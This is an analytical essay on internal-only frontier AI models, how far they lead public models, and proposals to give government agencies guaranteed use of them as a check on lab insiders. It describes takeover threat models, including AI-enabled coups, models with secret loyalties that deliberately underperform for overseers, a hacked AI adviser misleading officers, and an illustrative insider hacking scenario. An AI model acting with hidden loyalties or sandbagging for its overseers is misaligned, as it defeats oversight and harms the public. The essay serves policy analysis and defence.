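# Guaranteed government use of the most capable internal AI models as a check on lab insiders

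## What are internal-only AI models, and how far ahead of public ones are they?

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI), such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, use their newest models internally for weeks or months before releasing them, and may never release some of them. Their staff can therefore work with more capable systems than any customer, university or government department can obtain. Guaranteed government use is the idea that public bodies should have an assured right to use such a model for their own work as soon as its developer starts using it. Its advocates want to prevent a few executives and engineers from having abilities that the state lacks. How close that situation is depends partly on how far ahead the internal models are, which is hard for outsiders to establish because the companies hold nearly all the evidence.

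A frontier model is one at or near the highest level of general capability reached so far. Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that built it, whether or not outsiders ever get access. An undisclosed model is one used internally whose existence or abilities the company has not announced. Lab insiders are the executives and staff who can use models that outsiders cannot. The model access gap is the difference between insiders and a given outsider in which models they can use and under what conditions.

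### From training to release

A model's weights are the very large set of numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well. Anyone with a copy can run the model on their own machines, so developers keep the weights of their best models to themselves and serve users through an interface, which sends each request to the company's computers and returns the answer. Every answer uses inference compute, the computing power needed to run a trained model, and the amounts can be large. One of Anthropic's recent internal models took in about ten million tokens (fragments of words) per task on tests in which it worked through a programming job by itself, according to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, in *Anthropic最强Model 4首次曝光！RSI狂飙2倍速* (2026).

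Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 took a fairly typical route. It first appeared under a code name, "Model 3", in a report by METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models. According to 新智元, its training ended in August or September 2026. Anthropic let METR try an early snapshot, and by September 23 METR (2026) had judged it a substantial step above the company's earlier Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. METR published that judgement, along with the model's real name, on November 9, nearly seven weeks later. Anthropic's own staff did not have to wait for METR's evaluation or its publication.

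Labs often give a model to selected partners after their own staff have it but before the public does. *Under the Radar*, a policy paper from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, cites OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme that gives vetted defenders of computer networks a model before its wide release. Anthropic has similarly divided its strongest models. Trusted partners get Mythos, and the public gets Fable, a version of Mythos with reduced abilities in cyber operations, biology and AI research. According to *Beware delaying public deployment*, by July 2026 Anthropic had held the first Mythos back from the public for four months.

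Some of the delay is ordinary engineering. According to the America First Policy Institute, staff need weeks to train a model to refuse harmful requests, build the infrastructure that makes it cheaper to run, and improve it on tasks that customers care about. Meanwhile, the model is already good at writing code and running experiments, which is most of the work at AI companies. Anthropic reported that its staff each wrote eight times as much production code in the second quarter of 2026 as the average before 2025, and that AI wrote more than 80% of it. According to 新智元, staff estimated in informal polls at the company that AI made them about 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast in spring 2025 and about 12 times as fast with the internal Model 4 in October 2026. Self-reports like these are probably too high, since METR put the speed-up in the company's actual progress at around two. Even a twofold speed-up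 is a strong reason to start using a model the day it works, and a reason not to share it. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (Delaney and Acharya, 2025) asked why a firm would give competitors a tool that could speed up its own research.

Insiders may also use the models with fewer safeguards and more computing power. Safeguards are the trained refusals, filters and monitoring that limit what users can do with a model, and companies build many of them for the public release. The researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning warned that safeguards are often missing from internal use, Gioino (2026) reports in *'We can't trust them completely'*. Insiders can also spend far more inference compute on a problem than public users can. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, put the difference at something like 10,000 times. That figure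 is loose, but a large gap means that an insider and a public user may be able to do very different things with the same model.

### Information, testing and operational use

A government that wants to keep up with internal models could ask for information about them, access to test them, or operational use of them. Policy papers often call all three "access", although they differ considerably in how much they burden the company and what they let the government do.

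Information means facts about a model, such as that it exists, how it scores and how much computing power the company devotes to it. METR had this kind of knowledge about Anthropic's Model 4. Over eleven weeks from August to October 2026, METR staff reviewed internal data and held about fifteen interviews at the company, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They learned Model 4's benchmark scores, but according to 新智元, nobody outside Anthropic had tried the model by early November.

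Testers give a model tasks so that they can learn about it. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. It concluded that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, though the tasks were too few and too easy to establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. A tester needs the model for just days or weeks and only enough compute to run the tests.

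Operational use means that an agency does its own work with the model, such as searching its networks for flaws or analysing intelligence. This requires continuing service, permission to feed in sensitive data, staff who know how to get good results and enough inference compute. A test may show officials that a model can find serious flaws in widely used software, but the flaws in their own department's systems remain until someone uses the model on those systems. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, covers both testing and operational use. Under its voluntary framework, agencies may have a model for up to 30 days before the developer's other partners do, to test it and to harden networks with it.

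### Measurements of the gap

The best-documented early case is OpenAI's o3, a model trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI announced it in December 2024 and released it four months later, in April 2025. The Epoch Capabilities Index gives a rough measure of how far o3 was ahead of OpenAI's public models. The index, produced by the research group Epoch AI, combines results from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score, so it keeps rising after models have mastered any single test. o3 scores 147.1, and o1, OpenAI's best public model at the time of the announcement, scores 142.7. The 4.4-point gap is close to what the best public models gained in four months at that period's pace of 14 points a year. This comparison assumes that o3 was as good in December as it was in April, and it leaves out any time OpenAI's staff had with the model before the announcement.

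The America First Policy Institute estimates that undisclosed models at the top companies were about two months ahead of the best public models in early 2026. It gives no calculation, so the figure is best treated as an informed judgement.

METR had better evidence for the same period. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models for a report published in May 2026, which covered mid-February to mid-March. METR estimated each model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete with a given probability, measured by how long a skilled person would need. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, the best public models managed tasks of about 12 hours at a 50% success rate, and the internal ones probably 16 hours or more. At 80%, the figures were about an hour and a half for public models and three to four hours for internal ones. Internal models thus led by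 at least a third at the 50% rate and by a factor of two or more at the 80% rate, which suggests that their main advantage was reliability. These estimates are very uncertain, however. METR's range for the 12-hour figure ran from 5 to 61 hours.

The most detailed numbers come from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which charts Anthropic's public and internal models on AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* points out that AECI scores do not line up with the public Epoch scores because Anthropic mixes in internal benchmarks, so a point on one scale need not equal a point on the other. In *If it's not safe for the public*, Jacob Brinton used the chart to compare the best model inside Anthropic with the best publicly available one on each day from late February to late September 2026.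 The average gap was about 5 points. Other ways of counting gave him between 4.5 and 5.4 points. The higher figure accounts for the time in June when Anthropic withdrew Fable after the US government put export controls on it.

Converting points into time requires a rate of progress. METR found that Anthropic's scores rose by about 15 points a year until October 2025 and by about 29 points a year after that. At the newer rate, a 5-point gain takes about two months. METR's 95% confidence interval for the acceleration is 1.5 to 2.8 times the old rate, which gives a range of six to twelve weeks. Scores from early November give a similar result. Model 4 scored 178.6 and the public Claude Opus 5.5 scored 174.5, a difference of 4.1 points, or about seven weeks at the newer rate.

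In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a pseudonymous commentator gets a much smaller gap from the same chart, only 1.6 to 1.7 points, or three weeks. The commentator compares two internal snapshots with the public models that share their dates, guessing that each pair comes from the same underlying model. That guess looks doubtful for one pair, since METR soon afterwards identified the snapshot as Mythos 5.2, which was not public when the chart appeared. Even if the guess is right, the comparison measures what Anthropic changes in a model before releasing it. Brinton's comparison measures how far the best internal model is ahead of the best public one, which is the relevant quantity for a government deciding whether it needs access.

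Two months is therefore a fair central estimate for Anthropic in 2026. The chart dates each internal snapshot from the day most employees could use it, so any smaller group that had it sooner was further ahead. But outsiders can use the best public model from any company, which may be better than Anthropic's, so they may be less than two months behind. Nobody has published a comparable series for OpenAI or Google.

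### Will the gap widen?

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, expects the gap between internal and public models to widen, partly because the same delay covers more progress if progress speeds up. A two-month lag amounted to 2.5 points on Anthropic's index at the old rate and amounts to almost 5 now.

Patel also expects the delay itself to lengthen, because releasing a model will become more of a burden for the leading company and benefit it less. A release requires classifiers, product design, secure arrangements with cloud providers, legal work and extra training in skills such as making slides. An AI needs none of these to do AI research, and the work takes effort away from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems. Releases may also become unpopular. Patel thinks AI could begin to automate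 some white-collar jobs from end to end within a year or two, and a company that expects each launch to bring protests or new regulation has a reason to keep its progress private. Meanwhile, income from selling today's model becomes less important relative to the gains from reaching superintelligence first.

Safety worries can also widen the gap. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports, based on more than two dozen sources, that staff at both companies doubt whether their strongest models can ever be released. A model that is never released has no release lag to measure in months, and the gap grows until the company releases something as good. *Beware delaying public deployment* argues that holding a model back for safety testing also widens the gap unless development slows down as well.

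Patel's argument is based on incentives, and the measurements so far do not support it. The lag was four months for o3 and about two months in 2026, and Model 4's lead in November was slightly below the average for the preceding months. These figures come from different methods and mostly from one company, so they are weak evidence of a trend in either direction. Companies also have reasons to keep releasing models. They need revenue to pay for computing power, and they can lose customers when a rival releases a model. These pressures would have to weaken considerably before the leading company stopped selling models close to its best.

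Policy could also narrow the gap. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested a waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a newly trained model to help develop a stronger one. That would allow time to prepare the model for release, and Patel would go further and require public release during the wait. Fortune (2026) described reports that the US government's 30-day review would keep a submitted model in a high-security environment and limit employees' access to it. If the review works that way, it would also reduce the staff's lead while it lasts, at least for the models that companies submit.

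### What outsiders cannot observe

Companies approved the release of almost everything the public knows about the gap. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic invited METR in but kept the right to redact. Anthropic allowed the index scores to be published but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. According to 新智元, one of the redacted passages was a table forecasting the scores of Anthropic's models over the coming months. Such a table would have been the most direct evidence on whether the gap is about to grow.

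A company's public statements can differ in emphasis from what it believes. In August 2026 Anthropic published a document saying that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version gave a central estimate of just under two and called a higher figure plausible. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that the models Anthropic had in mid-July were already past the company's own early-warning threshold, which readers of the public version could hardly have worked out.

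Kwon and Casper (2026) examined AI rules enacted or proposed in 2025 and found their scope ambiguous enough for internal systems to escape them. Testing before release does not help if the danger comes earlier, as METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argued. Sometimes outsiders learn of an internal model only because something has gone wrong. The Office of Senator Banks (2026) noted that security incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic that summer had involved unreleased models. Some developers have no public model to compare with. Safe Superintelligence, started by OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, has never released one, and the America First Policy Institute writes that the US government cannot see what it has built.

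## Why might government use of these models restrain lab insiders?

The case for guaranteed government use does not assume that any particular executive has bad intentions. It is enough that some lab insider might, and that the state would then struggle to stop them. The argument has four steps:

1. Lab insiders have, or will soon have, AI abilities that would help a small group to seize power or escape the law.
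2. These abilities are decisive mainly when nobody else has them.
3. A government with the same model could detect such an attempt, defend against it and deter it.
4. The government should therefore have working use of each model as soon as the insiders do.

### Why exclusive access matters

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar worked out the first two steps in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They ask how a small group could take over a country using AI that is better than the best human experts at hacking, weapons design, strategy and persuasion. They think the most likely plotters are leaders of AI companies, heads of state and military officials.

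Ordinary coups need soldiers to obey and officials to keep the government running, and any of them may refuse or reveal the plot. AI could do their work instead. AI systems that replace soldiers or civil servants might openly obey a single leader, or they might have a hidden loyalty that someone trained into them. The authors also worry about exclusive access, in which only a few people can use the strongest AI. They consider this dangerous even if no army or ministry has adopted AI, and it is the risk that guaranteed government use addresses.

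People with exclusive access could break into military systems, design and build weapons in secret, or plan better than their political opponents. All of this depends on being ahead of someone, because a break-in fails if the defenders have already fixed the vulnerability, and opponents can block a legal manoeuvre they anticipated. The authors argue that rival groups could still keep one another in check if everyone had the same abilities.

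Davidson returned to this point in an AXRP interview, *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*. Leaders who want to dismantle checks and balances face a long struggle with courts, parliaments and parties, and they gain a large edge if they can deny those opponents AI as good as their own. Davidson also drew on the political scientist Naunihal Singh, who argues that a military coup succeeds once soldiers expect it to. A tenth of an army can win if the rest cannot tell how many others would resist. A small group may therefore need only a temporary advantage if it can make its victory look certain.

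In April 2025, "AI-Enabled Coups" said that these dangers required AI far more capable than any that then existed. Models have since become much better at hacking, but insiders could seize power by hacking military robots only if armies had widely replaced soldiers with robots, and armies still consist mainly of people. In late 2026, a rogue group of insiders could more plausibly spy, steal or sabotage than rule a country.

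The second step also holds better for some abilities than for others. A model that finds flaws in software helps defenders as well as attackers, so a defender who has it is better protected. But if a model helps someone design a pathogen, having the same model does not make anyone immune to the pathogen. The argument for government use is therefore strongest for cyber operations and strategy.

### How many should have a dangerous capability?

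Giving more people access to a capability reduces the risk of a coup but raises the risk that terrorists or hostile states get hold of it. Forethought compares the two risks according to who has access. If everyone has the capability, no group can exploit a monopoly on it, but terrorists have it too. If no one has it, both risks are low only as long as the guardrails hold, and if one person gets around them, that person becomes the sole holder. Forethought strongly advises against giving access to a single actor. For capabilities too dangerous to publish, it prefers a few trusted holders, such as auditors, AI safety institutes and more than one branch of government, with several parties monitoring the use.

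They think most capabilities carry negligible risk if made public, and they recommend different recipients for different capabilities. For strategic abilities that stay private, they want trusted outsiders to have the same access as the company's executives and the head of state. That comes close to guaranteed government use, but their recipients extend well beyond the executive branch, since a president with sole access would be as worrying as a chief executive with sole access.

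The comparison is qualitative and includes no probabilities for either risk. It also depends on the few holders being independent of one another, so a company and a ministry that work closely together count as one actor.

Anthropic's Project Glasswing shows how hard it is to say when access to a model is no longer exclusive. In spring 2026 the company gave the first Mythos, still closed to the public, to selected partners, including Apple, Amazon Web Services, Google and JPMorgan Chase, to find and repair flaws in important software. Supporters think this is the right order because defenders can strengthen their systems before attackers obtain similar models. Forethought had recommended much the same for cyber capabilities. Critics object that one private company decides which infrastructure is worth protecting and whom to trust, by its own criteria and without public accountability. OpenAI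 similarly planned to limit the strongest cyber abilities of its Astra model to trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

Glasswing gave outside partners access to the model, and the partners' repairs protect people who never use it. But a partner whose access depends on the company's goodwill is in a weak position to check that company. A guaranteed right of access would make the government more independent than a Glasswing partner, although everyone else would still depend on the company's choices.

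### From use to restraint

Government use of these models could restrain lab insiders in several ways, each requiring something different of the government beyond having the models.

Most directly, an agency can use the new model to find and repair flaws in its own networks before insiders with the same model can exploit them. In August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other firms warned in an open letter of "a limited window to strengthen cyber defenses", as Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reported. This mechanism assumes that the agency finds roughly the same flaws as the insiders, repairs them quickly, and controls the systems at risk, although private firms run many of those systems. Forethought adds that someone must watch the defenders, since a person who looks for flaws in order to patch them can also keep some secret to exploit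 later.

Using the models would also help officials check what a company tells them. Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, warns that governments may be unprepared for sudden breakthroughs because the leading labs understand the technology better than regulators do. He also thinks labs with superintelligence could use it to seize power (*The AI Balance of Power*). An agency that works with a model every day may notice abilities that a short test missed. How much this helps depends on what the company claims. The cryptography blog post *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) points out that anyone can check a complete attack on a code by running it and seeing whether it recovers the keys. A claim to have made an attack somewhat faster is harder to judge. A computer-checked proof helps, but human experts often have to confirm that the proved theorem matches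 the claim.

Checking also assumes that the government's copy behaves like the company's. Forethought describes a model with a secret loyalty that helps its master fully but deliberately underperforms for everyone else. Officials using such a model would be wrongly reassured about the company. They would be more likely to catch the deception if they could compare models from several companies, provided the others were nearly as capable.

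A third possibility is that officials use the model to counter AI advice and persuasion. Insiders with a model that is exceptionally good at strategy could plan lawsuits, lobbying and alliances that slower opponents fail to anticipate. Officials with the same model could ask it what a company in that position would do next and prepare a response. In one of Forethought's scenarios, most of a country's officers rely on the same AI adviser because it is the best available. Plotters hack it so that it tells all the officers at once that a coup already has the army's support. Officers who could consult a second, independent model would have a reason to doubt the message. In Singh's terms, the plotters would find it harder to make the coup look inevitable.

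This works only if good advice to the defender offsets good advice to the attacker, and nobody has shown that it does. An official who asks Anthropic's model how to restrain Anthropic must also trust the answer. Persuasion aimed at voters is even harder to counter. A government could use the model to detect and expose a covert campaign, but answering with its own persuasive AI would create another danger to democracy.

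Finally, government use might improve the state's bargaining position. A government that needs a company's model but has no right to it has reason to hesitate before fining or prosecuting the company. Segal sees no stable balance of power between AI firms and the state, and gives the example of the Pentagon, which labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk while using Claude in its operations in Iran. An assured right would make it harder for a company to withhold a model in retaliation. But a company that runs the model on its own computers could still switch it off during a dispute. Government use could also end up strengthening the company's position, because the more work an agency hands to a model, the more it loses if the service stops.

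### A hypothetical attack

Suppose ten people at a leading lab want to be able to blackmail or disable the government, and they have a new model that is very good at finding flaws in software. They need a way into ten separate government systems at the same time, because officials who lose just one can fall back on the others.

Without access to the lab's best internal model, officials have only the best public one, which is about two months behind. Insiders spend those months collecting security flaws that the older model misses. If each of ten systems has a 90% chance of containing a flaw that insiders know about and officials have not fixed, and these chances are independent, insiders get into all ten with probability 0.9^10, or about 35%.

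Now suppose the agencies get the same model on the first day. They search their own systems and repair what they can, and after some weeks the chance that any given system still has an open hole has fallen to 50%. The insiders' chance of getting into all ten is then about 0.1%. These numbers are invented, but in general even mediocre defence can be very effective when an attack needs many things to go right at once. The insiders also know that officials have the model, and they cannot be sure which holes are still open. A failed attempt would expose them, so some groups would not try.

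The result depends heavily on the systems' weaknesses being independent. Forethought warns that military systems may share weaknesses, particularly if one company's AI designed most of them. If all ten systems share one flaw, the insiders' chances are 90% without government use and 50% with it, a much smaller improvement. However, if officials find the shared flaw and can distribute the fix, one repair will fix all ten systems.

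The example also favors the officials by assuming that they have as much computing power and skill as the insiders, which may well be untrue. It also assumes that the insiders started no earlier. At Anthropic, a small group may have a model before most employees do, and an intruder who got in during that time may have left a hidden way back in. Fixing the original vulnerability does not remove the intruder, though officials with a strong model could search for signs of the break-in.

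### The cryptographic weaknesses of 2026

In 2026 the US government learned of a capability of this kind from the labs. In July, researchers used Claude Mythos Preview to find better attacks on two of the mathematical methods that keep online data private, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). The model significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, and found a new attack on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Anthropic published both results, neither of which endangered a system in use.

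The companies kept later findings private. On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government about the weaknesses and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They did not publish their methods or the exact discovery dates. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the private conversations began in the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects US ones, that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on the relevant mathematics. The companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

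On December 2, US agencies made the disclosures public, announcing that AI companies had made discoveries that affected some cryptography in current use but posed no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The NSA told operators of classified and military networks to speed up their move to newer methods. VandeHei reports that the administration had also asked the labs to pause this research. The NSA has pushed back on such reports (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*).

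Advocates of guaranteed use worry that the good outcome here depended on the companies behaving well. As far as the public record shows, the government learned of the weaknesses because the insiders chose to report them, and a group that wanted to exploit them would have kept quiet. If the NSA's mathematicians had been using the same models for their own work, they might have found the weaknesses without being told. Two companies found weaknesses separately, which suggests that a third capable team could have done so too, though it would still have had to ask the models the right questions and use enough computing power to answer them.

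This example is less clear-cut for two reasons. VandeHei writes that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them down, so the agency may not have depended entirely on the companies' word. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, asks whether the NSA already knew of the weaknesses and argues that the government's process for weighing secrecy against safety is biased. An agency that spies on foreign networks has a reason to keep a useful flaw secret. While it does so, government use doesn't stop insiders who find the same flaw from using it too.

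The episode also indicates roughly how long repairs take. Anthropic and OpenAI are moving their own systems to safer cryptography years ahead of schedule, but still don't expect to finish until the first half of 2027. Even a government that learned of such a weakness on the same day as the insiders would remain exposed for far longer than the labs' two-month lead.

### Would other checks do as well?

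The state can already use courts and police to seize a company's computers, but these powers may not be enough to restrain insiders. Officials need some evidence before they can ask for a warrant, and the insiders' advantage lies in abilities that officials do not know about. A strong enough model might also disrupt the computer systems that police and courts rely on.

The objection still has force because, if the state mainly lacks information, it could get much of it in easier ways. Forethought itself recommends that companies disclose what their models can do and how they use computing power, and that the law protect whistleblowers. Officials who learned of a plot from an employee could stop it with ordinary police work. Operational use of the models adds most when knowing about a danger is not enough, such as when someone must find and repair thousands of flaws.

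Insiders might also act before officials notice. A model may find a serious flaw within hours, while an agency needs time to install the model, let staff use it and act on the results. In the worst case, officials never receive the relevant model. Forethought expects that once AI can do AI research on its own, a small group could develop increasingly strong models without involving others. A right to use every internal model does little good if nobody has declared the model, so guaranteed use would need a duty to disclose and a way to enforce it.

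Forethought suggests that many people who might seize power are opportunists, who would take an easy chance but would not work for years to create one. Government use still makes easy chances rarer, even if it cannot stop a patient and determined group. This argument seems plausible, though nobody has evidence on what share of potential plotters are opportunists.

Patel's plan would spread the power more widely still by giving the public at least 90 days with a model before its developer could use it to build a successor. Developers could take time to add safeguards before the release, and the public version might refuse to do advanced AI research so that foreign rivals could not use it to catch up during the wait. Patel argues that models considered too dangerous to release are even less fit to build the next generation, because a company whose monitoring cannot catch a user making a bioweapon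 also cannot catch a group of AI agents corrupting the training data of future models.

Public release has an advantage over access for officials alone, because journalists, opposition parties, judges and rival companies could all use the model against a plot, including one by the government, without the government's permission. Public release is probably the better remedy for strategy and persuasion abilities, and it fits Forethought's advice to share them widely.

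The rule does much less about hacking. In Patel's example, Anthropic could use Mythos for AI research as long as the public had Fable, which has weaker cyber abilities. Insiders would then keep their lead in hacking, the ability the hypothetical plotters need most. The rule also covers only the building of a successor, so a group could use Mythos to attack government networks from the first day. Officials would need Mythos itself to find the same flaws in those networks, whether or not the public had Fable.

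## What exactly do the proposals ask for?

In July 2026 the America First Policy Institute proposed that US agencies should get an undisclosed model as soon as it is at least as good as anything else its developer has. Other groups want companies to report on their internal models, let examiners test them, or share them with rival labs. The proposals differ in when the duty begins, who benefits and why. Few were written mainly to prevent a power grab by lab insiders.

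### The undisclosed-models loophole

The America First Policy Institute argues that two US policies of June 2026 miss models that companies keep internal. Executive Order 14409 counts its 30 days back from the date when a developer plans to give a model to other trusted partners, and a model meant only for staff has no such date. The order's voluntary framework provides for talks about whether models "under development" qualify, but the institute could not tell whether this included access during development, or at what stage.

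The other policy was an export control. On June 12 the Commerce Department told Anthropic not to provide Mythos 5 or Fable 5 to foreign persons, including its own foreign staff, reportedly because users could get around the safeguards on the models' cyber abilities. A reportedly leaked copy of the letter named those two models and no successors. Some reports suggested that a successor to Mythos finished training later that month, in which case a foreign employee could have lost access to Mythos 5 but still used its better successor. Commerce had loosened the controls by the end of June, but any order that lists models by name will likewise fail to cover their successors.

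The institute describes four problems with leaving undisclosed models outside the rules:

1. Officials may not learn of a dangerous capability until thousands of employees have it.
2. A foreign state that steals an undisclosed model would have better cyber and bioweapons capabilities than the US government and industry have for defence.
3. Employees typically have unrestricted access, and one of them could use a model to attack American infrastructure. The institute worries particularly about espionage. It estimates that over half of the researchers at top AI companies are foreign nationals, and that perhaps as many as half of all the researchers are unvetted Chinese nationals.
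4. Undisclosed models are often new models, so restrictions on a known model do not apply to them.

Government access would help with some of these problems more than others. Officials would know what exists and could start repairing their systems. But access would not prevent the theft or the misuse, and every extra place that holds a copy of a model is another place to steal it from. Drafting the restriction to cover every model above some level of ability would solve the fourth problem, even if no official ever used such a model.

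### The institute's three options

The simplest option is to interpret the existing framework more broadly. The agencies that run it, including the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), would announce that the framework's phrase about models under development entitles them to undisclosed models. Participation would stay voluntary. Officials seem to have done the opposite so far. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that at White House meetings in August, they encouraged companies to share models as close to public release as possible instead of early ones. That makes sense if the aim is to check what the public is about to receive, because developers add safeguards late, but it does little to give officials the access that a company's staff already have.

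Under the second option, the president would require top companies to submit their undisclosed models to a group of agencies. This would apply to covered frontier models, which the executive order defines by cyber ability, and to models that would probably qualify if tested. The America First Policy Institute argues that awareness may not be enough, and that offices able to strengthen the country's defences should have the best cyber capabilities before those capabilities spread. That argument supports operational use, and this option comes closest to guaranteed government use.

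The paper still leaves out much of what a guarantee would need, including how long agencies would keep a model, how much inference compute they would get, and whether they would face safeguards that the company's staff do not. For example, if agencies got each model for 30 days, as under the executive order, and staff had it for two months before release, the agencies would lose access halfway through the period when they needed it most.

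The third option is for companies to report regularly, perhaps monthly, to the NSA, the Treasury and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body. They would report benchmark scores, the computing power used to run undisclosed models, and weaknesses in the models and their infrastructure. The reports could be compulsory or voluntary. Officials would know roughly how far behind they were but would have no new tools for catching up.

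### Proposals for disclosure only

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a Washington advocacy group, has worked out the reporting approach in more detail. In October 2026 it proposed a framework to give the government a closer look at how companies use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) had already described such a system in August. Companies would file confidential quarterly reports on how far they had automated their research, including the share of computing power that went to autonomous work and the share of AI output that a human checked. They would also have to report any material change in that automation within four business days of discovering it.

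Quarterly reports are slow compared with insiders' lead. If staff started using a model the day after a filing, it would not appear in a regular report for three months, and a two-month lead would be over by then. Monthly reports would cut the longest delay to one month. The four-day rule is much faster, but it applies only to changes in research automation. A model that was far better at hacking but no better at research might not trigger it.

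ARI's August plan would also let senior officials order a company to stop using a model internally in an emergency, a power the institute does not ask for. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. Such an order could remove the insiders' advantage without giving anyone else the model. But like a search warrant, it depends on officials knowing about the danger first.

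Several other proposals also do not ask for operational use. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups asked Senate leaders for mandatory, independent audits and for more examination of models before both internal and external deployment. Gold (2026) reports in *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* that senators were meanwhile working on a measure to have the Federal Trade Commission enforce disclosure rules. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* focuses on testing, independent evaluation and a legal power for the government to block dangerous deployments.

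The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, does discuss insider power. It warns that automated research could widen the gap between internal and public models and give the leading company large advantages in business, hacking or persuasion. It calls these risks speculative but worth taking seriously. It recommends more transparency and a more capable government, including a budget of at least $84 million a year for CAISI. It generally prefers public disclosure to reports that only officials see, as Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* explains. Public disclosure would help courts, journalists and legislators as well as the executive branch, though companies could share less of their sensitive information than in confidential reports.

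### Proposals to share the models themselves

*Could internal model transparency tame the AI race* proposes a rule much like guaranteed government use, but with access going to rival labs. Once a company uses a model internally, it would have to offer the model to researchers at other labs too. The aim is to make automated AI research less attractive. If Anthropic builds a better coding model, Google DeepMind can use it to improve its own products, so Anthropic gains less from building it. According to the essay, the rule would also make it harder for one company to end up in sole control of the most powerful model.

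The essay acknowledges several drawbacks to sharing. It would probably speed up AI progress in the short term, because companies that had fallen behind could rejoin the race. A developer might also serve a weakened version or charge more than anyone could afford, and a government with a right to use the model would face the same two problems. Rival labs are also an imperfect check, because their own staff would become insiders with the same abilities.

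Forethought wants several independent parties to have access, and proposes that governments require this through procurement terms, regulation and legislation. Procurement is the most modest of the three, because a government can set conditions on what it buys without having general power over AI companies. But a company can avoid those conditions by giving up the contract.

The table compares the proposals that specify when the duty would begin.

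| Proposal | When the duty begins | Who gets what | Main purpose | Compulsory? | Who pays? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| America First Policy Institute, option 1 | A model matches or beats the company's best on the cyber benchmark | Agencies get access | Cyber defence | No | Not stated |
| Option 2 | The same, for models that are or probably would be covered | Agencies get access | Cyber defence | Yes | Not stated |
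| Option 3 | Fixed dates, perhaps monthly | Agencies get reports | Awareness | Either | Not stated |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation, August plan | Every quarter, and within four business days of a material change | A federal regulator gets reports | Oversight of automated research | Yes | Not stated for reports; developers pay private examiners |
| *Could internal model transparency tame the AI race* | Internal use begins | Rival labs get use | Slowing the race | Yes | Rival labs |

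### Would a rule for cyber defence restrain insiders?

The America First Policy Institute bases its case on cyber defence and espionage, while the argument about insider power comes mainly from Forethought and others. The two purposes largely overlap for hacking, because an agency that uses the newest model to search its networks for flaws will find some of the same ones whether it is worried about Chinese intelligence or a lab's chief executive.

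A rule against espionage can usually rely on executives to cooperate, because theft of a model harms the company too, but a rule against insider power has to work when the executives are the suspects. Executives who were plotting would have no reason to join a voluntary scheme, and under a compulsory one they could misreport a model's score or not disclose the model at all.

The disclosure proposals include ways to find undeclared models, which a right of access lacks. ARI's August plan would legally protect whistleblowers and assign each developer a permanent team of government examiners, modelled on the Federal Reserve's supervision of the largest banks. Examiners who regularly inspect a company are more likely to discover an undeclared model than an agency that waits for the company to submit its models.

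The two purposes can also conflict. If officials fear foreign spies, they may press a company to limit its best models to a small group of vetted staff. This makes theft harder, but it also makes access more exclusive, which Forethought considers dangerous. The choice of recipients raises a similar problem, because the Treasury, the NSA and CISA all belong to the executive branch. That is reasonable for defending networks, but it leaves courts and legislators without access.

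### Hard cases for the trigger

All three options in the institute's paper use the same threshold. The duty begins when a model's capabilities are "at or surpassing the best otherwise available within the company" on the government's classified cyber benchmark, whatever the model's stage of development. Because the comparison is with the company's own best model, the threshold rises automatically as AI improves. A company also can't escape the duty by saying it doesn't plan to release a model.

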